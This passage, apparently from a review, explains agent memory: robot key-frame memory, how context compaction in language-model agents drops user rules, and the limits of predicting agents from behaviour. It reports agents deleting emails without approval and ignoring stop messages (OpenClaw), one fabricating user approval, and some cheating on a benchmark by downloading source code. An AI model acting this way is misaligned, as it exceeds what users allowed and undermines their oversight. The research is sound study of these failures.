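These results don't settle whether Workspace Models would beat Big Picture Policies in the original drawer search. The key-frame robot was a reimplementation that used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A script produced the simulated demonstrations, so they varied less than demonstrations by people. The researchers also trained each memory network from only one random starting point, and 100 trials of one network can't show how much the results would differ after another training run.

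The method doesn't solve the storage problem for long sessions either. The policy receives only a short list of numbers, but the network that produces the list still attends to everything since the start of the task, so its cache grows at every step, as in other transformers. Dashora and colleagues suggest a recurrent version to avoid this.

They also ran a small experiment that casts doubt on collecting more data as a general solution. A simulated agent saw once, at a random moment, whether to go left or right, and had to act on this later. With full history as input, its success fell as the task grew longer. More demonstrations helped, but the improvement seemed to level off before the agent became reliable. In the mug task, more data did let the agent with plain history catch up, so it may be enough for some tasks but not others.

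### Who decides what matters

In both methods, a person writes the questions that decide what the robot remembers. For the drawer search, Sobol Mark and colleagues told the model to count only the small white cabinets and ignore anything in the background. For the mug task, they asked whether the gripper had just closed on a mug. Workspace Models need similar questions for each task, along with a list of objects to track. The designers have therefore worked out much of what is relevant before the robot starts to learn.

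Sobol Mark and colleagues suggest that language models could write such questions for new tasks, but they haven't tested this. They measured how much imperfect frame selection hurt the robot's performance in the mug task. The robot succeeded in 60% of trials with the key frames that Gemini chose and in 70% when it always received the first image of the session, which shows which mug is in the machine. The small difference suggests that Gemini followed its instructions well, but the experiment didn't test whether a model could work out for itself what to watch for.

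A household robot would need to remember objects it wasn't looking for. Suppose someone asks the drawer-searching robot, after it has found the key, where it saw the scissors. If they were in a drawer, a key frame may happen to show them, although the policy has never learned to look for scissors there. If the robot saw them on the table between two searches, the program saved no key frame at that moment, and the robot would have to look for them again.

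## Language-model agents: what session summaries keep and lose

Unlike the robots in these experiments, a language-model agent usually has to decide what to remember. It consists of a language model and a program. The program carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, and adds each result to the text of the session, which the model works from at every step. On a long job, this text outgrows the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The program then uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the text with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes.

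### How compaction works

Most programs go through four steps:

1. The program counts the tokens in the session and starts compaction when they pass a threshold. Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does so at 90% of the context window by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.
2. It sends a model the session with a request for a summary. This is usually the same model that does the work.
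3. It puts the summary in place of the messages it covers, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes. The developer's own instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, normally stay as they were, and many programs also keep the latest messages.
4. The agent carries on from the summary.

Some developers compact much sooner. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, note that Anthropic recommends a threshold of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

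The request for a summary is short and general. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two requests. Anthropic's asks for anything that would help the model continue, including the state of the work, the next steps and what the model has learned. The other, called Pi, has seven headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

Summarizing shrank 100,000-token sessions by a factor of 182 on average, and the summaries of longer sessions were not much longer. Given Anthropic's request for a summary, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote about 670 tokens on a 10,000-token session and about 860 on one ten times as long. The second summary had to cover ten times as much material in nearly the same space, which left less room for any one instruction from the user.

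A language-model agent's state is the text in its context window plus any files it can read. Compaction is a step of the update rule, and it can leave agents with different histories in the same state. Suppose one user tells an agent to list emails for deletion and wait for approval, while another user tells a second agent to delete them straight away. If both summaries read "going through the inbox to remove old newsletters", the two agents are in the same state, and neither can tell which instruction it received.

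Losses build up because each new summary is written from the previous summary and whatever has happened since, without the original messages. If every summary had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would survive ten summaries only 35% of the time. Once a summary drops the rule, later ones can't restore it unless it appears somewhere else, for example because the user has repeated it.

### The OpenClaw case

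In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, lost an instruction. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction.

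A screenshot shows the agent running commands to move old emails to the trash in bulk. Over three minutes Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent to shut it down. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

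There is little public evidence about the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue and records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the number deleted in the hundreds, but an AI wrote that text. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", and none of Yue's messages was just that word.

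### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a controlled version. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from the archive of the energy company Enron. The agent could list, read, send and delete emails. It was instructed to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it using the Pi request, which OpenClaw also uses. The agent then received a message such as "Keep going", but no message authorised a deletion.

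The researchers ran 20 sessions up to compaction, then continued each one five times with slightly different wording, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The percentages are rough because they come from only 20 different summaries, but the difference is large.

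The researchers then repeated the 100 continuations from the same summaries, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote text resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete command in the same step, and it went on to delete eight emails. The missing rule therefore explains many of the deletions, but not all. A summary can also change the task. In one session, it described the job as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

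### Work survives better than rules

Deleting an email leaves a visible trace. In many jobs an agent can lose a rule and still produce good work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured both the quality of the work and the survival of the rules. Their agents worked for hours on three kinds of task:

- reproducing the results of machine-learning papers (PaperBench);
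- rebuilding a program that the agent could run but whose source code it couldn't see (ProgramBench);
- training a small language model to do better on a test (PostTrainBench).

Raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut the average number of compactions per run from 15 to 2 for GPT-5.4, and from about 5 to fewer than 1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to the threshold. It scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

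The result covers three papers and two programs, and the scores on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion. The highest threshold was only 38% of the larger windows, because the tasks seldom produced enough text to reach a higher one. Within that range, the two newer models seem to have lost little that they needed for the work.

The agents could safely forget details of their work because it was saved on disk. An agent that no longer remembers which functions it has written can open the file and look, just as a robot can see which drawers it has left open. The rules of the task were not saved there. In ProgramBench, the user's first message sets out three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After compaction, the agent could know these rules only from the summary.

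On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51. A language model judged whether each rule was present, and a person checked 110 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts. In most of their disagreements, the language model had counted a rule as kept and the person hadn't, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

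Repeated summarising explains only part of this rise. Opus, which loses the fewest rules of the three models, also compacted least often, so the later summaries came mainly from the other two. The risk of losing a rule also varied between summaries. The first summary kept each rule about 69% of the time. If each later summary had independently done the same, about 3% of the rules would have been left by the tenth, but 36% were. A rule that gets into the first summary evidently has a fair chance of staying in later ones.

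Some agents cheated, for example by downloading the original source code. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules from summaries can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it.

They also studied 44 coding sessions that real people had with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model read the messages before a compaction and extracted 269 requirements that were still in force, and another judged whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about features to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

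Salle and colleagues think this happens because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can't build a feature without knowing what the feature should do, but it can easily keep working without knowing that a file is off limits. By the one-step test, the agent needs both kinds of instruction, because both affect how much the user will value the result. But the request for a summary emphasizes progress, which requires only the instructions about the feature.

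### Is the missing rule the cause?

Besides altering the rules, compaction shortens the text, removes earlier refusals and restates the task, and any of these might change what an agent does. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated some of these effects with short simulated office tasks. Each began with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. After a stretch of routine work, the user asked for something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, so no judge had to interpret it.

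None of the seven models tested broke a rule while it was still in the text. They broke it in 30% of trials after the text had been compacted once into a summary, and in 47% of trials when they had never received the rule. For 81 of the trials with compaction, three language models voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 trials where it was judged to be present, but broke it in 40% of the 63 trials where it was judged to be missing.

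In this comparison, summaries that lost the rule may also have been worse in other ways, so Chen edited the summaries directly. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rules when it read a full session of 5,900 tokens. It broke them in 60% of trials when given a summary with the rule removed, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so the missing rule caused the violations in this test.

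Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. For each pair of models, the table shows the share of 15 trials in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acting | GLM-5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked like the safest agent in the main test, with no violations after compaction. The table suggests that this was mostly because it writes safer summaries, since it broke the rule about half the time when given DeepSeek's. The agent also matters, contrary to Chen's conclusion that only the summariser does. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule in 5 of 15 trials, while DeepSeek broke it in 14.

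The kind of rule also mattered. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to the organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing private data. Models learn the general norms in training and keep them in their weights, which compaction doesn't change, while a company's spending limit exists only in the text.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the tests are better evidence of how losing a rule changes behaviour than of how often agents lose one in ordinary use. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a test with repeated compaction, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

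### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Estimates of how often rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that it kept 17% of standing constraints, which are instructions on how a task may be done that apply for the rest of the session. Salle and colleagues found that it kept 81% of the requirements in their real coding sessions.

The gap is partly due to what each study counted. More than a third of Salle and colleagues' requirements described features to build, which summaries rarely lose. Wang and colleagues counted only instructions that could be lost without affecting the main task, such as using metric units or drafting emails without sending them. But even the instructions about how to work survived 64% of the time in the real sessions, so the gap must have other causes too.

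Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and inserted them into existing histories of about 100,000 tokens, normally in the user's first message. They made one group of histories long enough by joining an average of 128 separate chatbot conversations in each. The constraint explicitly applied to the whole session, but little of what followed had anything to do with it. In a real coding session, by contrast, the instructions concern the work in progress, and the user may give them shortly before compaction. A constraint's position has a large effect on whether the summary keeps it. In histories of agents using tools, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi request kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last.

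The models differed too. Wang and colleagues mostly tested fairly small open models, and their 17% is an average over eight methods and three kinds of history. Two of the methods don't use a language model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual tokens. Both lost practically every constraint, and without them the average is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, working with longer histories, kept from 7% to 98%. The Pi request produced both extremes, 7% with the joined-up chatbot conversations and 98% with research sessions.

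The artificial sessions can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, along with records of agents working on those bugs. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. The two studies used different models on different sessions, so their figures don't show how much each factor contributes, and neither 17% nor 81% is a good estimate for agents in general.

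### When a plan becomes a fact

Summaries also add material that wasn't in the session. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summary prompts from widely used agent programs and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. A model answering one of these prompts has to plan as well as record, and the agent that reads the summary can't tell which parts describe what happened.

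GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 667 summaries in response to OpenClaw's request while working on simulated phone and office apps. Another model checked whether each entry contained anything from the apps' output or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the entries listing names and identifiers contained nothing from either source, compared with 67.7% of the to-do items. Those to-do items aren't necessarily wrong, since they may be sensible plans or repeat the user's request.

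In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. The earlier output supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and gave no support for the other 22. In one run, the user had asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do item to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend didn't want. Agents that succeed presumably follow their summaries too, so these failures don't show that following an entry is usually a mistake.

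The model made most of these errors anew in each summary rather than copying them from the previous one. Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, and the model added about four new ones each time, so correcting one summary wouldn't keep such errors out of the next.

Chen and colleagues, who built a system called Slipstream, found that about 90% of the errors they examined in coding and web research came from omissions. In one case, an agent was looking for a person who fitted several clues. It had partly checked a candidate named Tom, who was the right answer, and had two others still to check. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. In another case, the user wanted a function removed from one file and left in a second, but the instruction in the summary was to remove it everywhere.

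A model writing a summary can't know which details the rest of the job will require. Whether Tom matters depends on what the agent learns about the other two candidates.

### Doing without compaction

When sessions are short, a context window large enough to keep everything works better than summaries. In Min and Chen's tests on the simulated apps, where the text stayed within about 12,500 tokens on average, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84% of tasks with the full history, 77% with OpenClaw's summaries, and 53% when it simply dropped the oldest messages.

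Longer inputs can also make a model less accurate, even though a transformer's cache still holds every token. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, although all the relevant information was present. Chroma, a database company, called the effect "context rot" in a report the same year.

Wang and colleagues tested how often models obeyed a standing constraint after reading either a full session or only a summary of it. The models chose between two responses to a new request, one of which obeyed the constraint. The table shows how often three open models chose that response, for sessions of about 100,000 tokens. In the last column, the researchers added the constraint after the summary, just before the new request.

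| Model choosing the response | Full session, no constraint | Full session, constraint in first message | Summary of that session | Summary, constraint added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |

A constraint at the start of the full session made almost no difference for Qwen and Gemma. Both did better with the summary, even though only 18.5% of the summaries contained the constraint. The summaries that contained it could account for about 10 of the 15 percentage points by which Qwen improved on the first column. The rest must have another cause, perhaps that Qwen answers more sensibly after a short text. Compaction reduced gpt-oss's compliance, but the constraint had already lost more than half its effect in the full session.

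In the last column, the text is shorter than in the second and the constraint comes at the end, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of length from the effect of position. The comparison does show that a rule can be in the context window and still have little influence on what the model does. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with up to 380,000 tokens as with up to 160,000.

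### Storing rules separately

The results in that last column suggest keeping the rules separate from the summary and adding them back afterward. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. The program attached the list to the summary after every compaction. The list captured 90–95% of the rules, and the share of responses that obeyed them rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

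Asking for a better summary helped much less. The researchers added a sentence to Anthropic's request, telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. The share of constraints that survived in the chatbot conversations rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. Users can also make an instruction more likely to survive by calling it important or repeating it, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 times.

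In Chen's version, the program keeps the rules word for word and inserts them after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. The agents also completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full session, so the reminder didn't make them refuse more. Chen also found no loss when the rule was in the system prompt, but users often can't edit that.

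Some products have a place for permanent rules. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put any rule that must survive compaction in CLAUDE.md, a file in the project's main folder. The program reloads this file after compaction. Rules attached to particular files or subfolders enter the session only when the agent opens a matching file, and the summary can omit them. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw wrote the instruction to wait into a similar file, MEMORY.md, according to Tom's Hardware.

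A separate list can become outdated when rules change. In Wang and colleagues' design, the small model only adds to the list. If the user later says "go ahead and delete them", the list will still contain the instruction to wait, and the agent will have to work out which instruction applies. Some networks in the maze experiments had the same trouble with outdated signals. The list also covers only what the user writes, so it misses any rule that the agent reads in a company document.

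### Removing something other than the rules

Another approach is to remove the bulky material first. Most of the text in a long session is usually tool output, such as the contents of files and web pages. In a technique called masking, the program replaces old output with a short placeholder and leaves all the messages in place. Anthropic offers masking as an alternative to summaries, as its *Context editing* describes. In Yue's case, the emails filled the context window, and masking the old ones would have left the instruction to wait untouched.

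Salle and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents that masked old output solved as many programming problems as agents that used summaries, at lower cost. Salle and colleagues tested masking combined with summaries, which they used only when the session grew too long, and the scores were close to those with summaries alone. In a very long session, masking only postpones the length problem, because messages and the agent's notes keep accumulating. It can also remove output that the agent needs again, although the agent can often reopen the file or repeat the search.

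Saving the full session to disk before compaction preserves everything, but it didn't improve on ordinary summaries in any of Salle and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that doesn't know it has forgotten a rule has no reason to search the saved session for it. Using a cheaper model to write the summaries was also risky. Summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, though they did no measurable harm to Claude Opus 4.6.

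### Checking the summary

A program can also check the summary before the agent relies on it. Min and Chen's check deletes every entry that has no source in the tools' output or the previous summary. In four combinations of model and test, this raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. Their agent always keeps the user's original request word for word, so the summary doesn't have to repeat it. If a program also replaces the user's messages with the summary, the same check could delete the user's rules, because they don't come from a tool.

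In Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full text while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in those few extra steps, and has it corrected if it doesn't. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. It also cut running time by up to 39.7%, because the agent didn't have to wait. In the coding tasks, 88% of the summary errors that changed the agent's course did so within three steps. But a rule that rarely matters may play no part in those steps; for example, an agent that is still reading emails has no reason to mention that it mustn't delete them.

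None of these methods guarantees that the agent will follow a rule it still has. In 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even after a reminder. The delete command in Wang and colleagues' simulated inbox worked without further approval. If the email program had required the user to confirm each deletion, the emails would have been safe whatever the summary left out.

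## How limited memory affects prediction, by the agent and of the agent

An agent that has lost part of its history may be unable to predict events that follow a simple rule. People who don't know what it has lost may also be unable to predict what it will do.

### A regular world can look random

Suppose a lamp repeats a fixed pattern: on, on, off, on, on, off. An agent that remembers its last two observations always knows what comes next. An agent that remembers only the latest one knows that the lamp comes on after "off", but after "on" it sees the lamp stay on or go off equally often. More data won't help this agent, because it will only confirm these even odds.

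Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, measure this loss with a "predictive gap", the information that the history holds about the next observation and the agent's memory lacks:

I(history; next observation | agent state).

For the lamp, the forgetful agent lacks one bit after each "on" and nothing after each "off". Two steps in three follow an "on", so its gap averages 2/3 of a bit per step. The agent that remembers two observations has no gap. Fiderer and colleagues calculate how much energy an agent can extract from its surroundings. They find that when the agent's actions affect what it observes next, the most efficient agent generally doesn't keep everything that would help it predict, so a gap isn't always a defect.

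Forgetting can also make a fixed world seem to change, as it does for the robot that can't tell a corridor with a locked door from one with an open door.

### Limiting distortion

Abel and colleagues ask how well an agent's state predicts the agent's own success. Suppose the agent is in some agent state and later returns to it. It has the same policy and update rule both times, so if it can expect to earn more on one occasion than on the other, the reason must lie in something its state doesn't record. The distortion from time t is the largest such difference:

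δₜ = the largest value of |v(h) − v(hh′)|.

Here h is a history of at least t steps, and hh′ is a continuation of h that returns the agent to the same agent state. The performance v is a measure of the reward the agent can expect from then on, such as its long-run average. As t grows, there are fewer pairs of histories to compare, so δₜ never rises. Its limit is called the *limiting distortion*.

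The distortion that Dong and colleagues use compares the best reward available after merged histories, while this version compares what the agent will actually earn. In the drawer search, the robot that remembers only the last drawer it opened picks at random among the other five. After any failure, the key is in one of those five drawers, so the next opening succeeds with probability 1/5, whatever the robot has forgotten. The robot's state therefore predicts its chance of success exactly, and its limiting distortion is zero, even though it searches badly. By Dong and colleagues' measure, the same memory had a distortion of at least 0.71.

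A robot that opens the drawers in order also has a limiting distortion of zero, as long as nobody interrupts it. If people sometimes ask it to put a spoon in drawer 5, its memory can hold "5" after two different searches. It may have searched drawers 1 to 5, so drawer 6 must contain the key, or only drawers 1, 2 and 5, so drawer 6 has a one in three chance of containing it. If such interruptions never stop, and v is the chance that the next opening succeeds, the limiting distortion is at least 2/3.

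Abel and colleagues prove that in a fully observed environment, the distortion is zero at all times for any agent that always stores its latest observation. The observation is the environment state, so when the agent returns to an earlier agent state, the environment is also back in the state it was in then, and every possible future is as likely as before. This holds even while the agent is learning, because its agent state includes everything it has learned. Zero distortion therefore doesn't mean that the agent has finished learning or that it performs well.

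The contrasting example is a more constrained learner in a world with two environment states, where it can stay or move. One state gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. The learner's observations show which state it is in, but it doesn't store them. It keeps only a table with an estimated value for each action, and it uses the same two entries in both environment states. The table can be identical in either place, so the same agent state can precede either reward. Because the learner keeps visiting both places, this ambiguity never goes away.

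### Finite agents repeat themselves, usually too late to help

For someone predicting an agent from outside, finite memory seems to guarantee that the agent's behavior will eventually repeat. If a deterministic agent has S states and its deterministic world has X, the two together have at most S × X combinations. Each combination leads to exactly one next combination, so one must recur within S × X steps, and everything repeats from then on.

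The guarantee rarely helps, because S × X is usually enormous. A memory of 20 bits has 1,048,576 states. Suppose the robot's world consists only of the key's position and whether each of the six drawers is open, which makes 6 × 64 = 384 environment states. The limit is then about 400 million steps, or 93 days at 50 steps a second. Adding twenty light switches to the room raises the limit to about 270,000 years.

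The pair may start to repeat much sooner, but an observer who sees only the robot's behaviour can't be sure that it has. A robot with a hidden ten-bit counter could run the same search 1,000 times and then do something else.

If chance plays a part, a finite agent and a finite environment are no longer guaranteed to repeat exactly, but Fiderer and colleagues show that they settle into a cycle of fixed statistical patterns. Long-run averages become stable, so an observer could learn how many drawers the robot opens per search on average, but not necessarily which drawer it will open next.

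### The fewest states that reproduce future behaviour

An observer needs to know only enough of an agent's state to work out what the agent will do. Abel and colleagues define an agent's minimal size from time t as the smallest n for which, after every possible history of at least t steps, some agent with n states would behave exactly as the original does from then on. This number can't grow with t, and the value it settles at is the *limiting size*. It resembles the number of states in the strategy's ε-transducer, but excludes states that matter only for events that can't occur in the agent's environment.

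An agent that compares two slot machines for a year and then plays only one of them has a limiting size of 1, however much it stored during that year. An agent that settles on a memoryless policy has a limiting size of at most the number of possible observations. If its policy uses the last k observations, its limiting size is at most that number to the power k.

Behaviour can become predictable before rewards do. Abel and colleagues describe an agent with one state and one action, in a world where the reward is 0 for the first ten steps and 1 per step afterwards. The agent's behaviour is fixed from the start, but until step ten its state isn't enough to predict its upcoming reward. Rewards become predictable first if an agent switches between two actions for ten steps and then sticks to one, in a world where the reward is always the same.

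The limiting size depends on the environment. If nobody ever asks the robot about scissors, an observer can ignore whatever it remembers about them. Once someone does ask, differences in what it remembers may affect its behaviour for the first time.

### The same observation, a different action

Hidden memory makes an agent look inconsistent. A robot that searches six drawers in order opens drawer 1 at one moment and drawer 4 at another, although the drawers are all shut and look the same both times. An observer who predicts from the current image alone does best by always guessing drawer 1, which is right only 29% of the time because an average search takes 3.5 openings and one of them is drawer 1. An observer who also remembers which drawer the robot opened last can predict every choice correctly.

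The observer's memory therefore limits prediction too. Tests are similarly limited if they never put the agent in the states it will reach in use. The email agent, for example, behaved well on a small inbox but not on a large one.

### How many tests a hidden memory requires

The mathematician Edward Moore showed in 1956 that if two hidden states of an n-state machine can ever lead to different outputs, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference.

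We can see why by sorting the states into groups that give the same outputs for every single input, then for every sequence of two inputs, and so on. Each extra input either splits a group or leaves all the groups as they were. If no group splits, any given input moves all the states in a group to the same group, so longer sequences can't separate them either. A single input produces at least two groups, and there can never be more than n, so the splitting ends by n − 1 inputs. A 20-bit memory could need a test of 1,048,575 inputs, which takes nearly six hours at 50 a second.

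Choosing the right sequence requires a diagram of the machine. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a box has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. After an hour of experiments without a diagram, 1 seems to turn the light on and 0 seems to turn it off. But another box might behave the same way until someone presses 1 four times in a row.

If the tester can reset the box and knows that it has at most K states, a finite number of tests is enough to determine how it behaves. Any two such boxes have at most 2K states between them, so by Moore's result, if they behave differently, some sequence of at most 2K − 1 presses will reveal the difference. For K = 4, the tester can try all 2⁷ = 128 sequences of seven presses. For K = 64, there are about 1.7 × 10³⁸ sequences to try.

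A tester who has the intended design and only wants to check that the box matches it needs far fewer tests. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described test suites that catch every faulty machine with up to a chosen number of extra states. The tester brings the machine to each state in the design, tries every sequence of inputs up to one longer than the number of extra states, and then checks which state the machine has reached. Each possible extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs, so with two buttons, ten extra states mean about 1,000 times as many tests. If the design has six bits of memory and the box may have seven, there could be 64 extra states, and the suite grows by a factor of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

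No test suite can avoid this growth, because the extra states may work like a combination lock. The box uses them to count correct presses in a secret code, starts again after a wrong one, and changes its behaviour only when the code is complete. Any code is possible, so a suite that catches every such box has to try every code. Ordinary faults are often much easier to find, and a tester who accepts some risk of missing a lock can stop far sooner.

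Moore also proved that no finite test suite is enough unless the number of states is limited. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that the state changes a tester has recorded may be all that the machine can do, or only some of what a larger machine can do. Observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. If a deterministic robot opens six different drawers in response to the same view, it must have at least six states, but it might have a million.

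A limit has to come from somewhere else, such as the size of the robot's memory chip. An engineer can also wipe the memory before each search so that the robot can't act on a count of earlier searches.

### Predicting decisions in new situations

Even without hidden memory, past behaviour may not reveal what an agent will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer under generous assumptions:

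- The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The observer sees the agent's inputs and decisions, and the utility that results.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where people have observed it.

The observer doesn't know what the model implies about other environments. Suppose a change will fix some condition that used to vary. Let p be the share of past cases in which the condition already held, and u(d) the average utility of decision d in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the decision doesn't affect how often the condition holds, and the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

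p × u(d) > p × u(d*) + (1 − p).

The left side is the lowest utility that the agent's model could assign to d, and the right side is the highest it could assign to d*. The observer knows how both decisions turn out in the familiar share p of cases. In the other cases, the model might predict that d always fails and d* always succeeds.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Of the patients it has seen, 40% had good blood pressure, and in that group treatment A worked every time and treatment B half the time. A second drug will now give every patient good blood pressure. The agent might still choose B, even though A did better in that group. Under the agent's model, A's success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 20% to 80%. One model that fits all the data predicts 80% for A and 20% for B, and another predicts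 40% for A and 80% for B. The observer can't tell which model the agent uses. If more than two-thirds of the earlier patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates, the observer could rule out B.

If the observer and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions, and so can data about the new patients. The result extends to agents whose models are slightly wrong, or that only roughly maximise utility, but the observer can then rule out fewer decisions.

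These limits apply when an observer sees only the agent's behaviour, and knowing about its memory can help. If the agent's inputs and memory are the same for patients who take the second drug and patients who don't, it has to treat them alike, and the observer can predict its choices from its past choices. Prediction is harder when the observer can't see the agent's memory, because the agent may treat two patients with identical charts differently.

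### Modelling what people leave out

A prediction may therefore improve if it starts from the agent's simplified version of the problem instead of the full one. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested this idea on people. Their model assumes that a planner picks out some of the objects in a scene, plans as if the others weren't there, and then has to act in the real scene. The best selection c has the highest value of

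(utility of the resulting plan in the real scene) − (number of objects in c).

In the experiments, people moved a dot through a maze to a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Roughly, an obstacle is worth thinking about only if overlooking it would add more than one step to the route. With seven obstacles, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of obstacles to think about, and the researchers calculated the value of each set.

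In the first experiment, 161 people each went through twelve such mazes and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The model's predictions for the 84 obstacles were strongly related to the average ratings. A second set of mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. They were better at recalling the obstacles the model predicted they would consider.

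Ho and colleagues tested whether people remembered some obstacles simply because they were easy to see or close to the route. They showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same length of time, with a task that involved no planning. Another 80 followed a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and several search methods, by removing each one from a combined forecast. On all nine measures, removing the model's prediction reduced accuracy the most or second most.

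This is good evidence that people plan with a predictable selection of the obstacles. But the experiments measured which obstacles people noticed and remembered, not whether the model predicts their routes better. They also don't show how people find a good selection. The researchers' program planned with every selection in turn, which takes much more work than planning once with all the obstacles.

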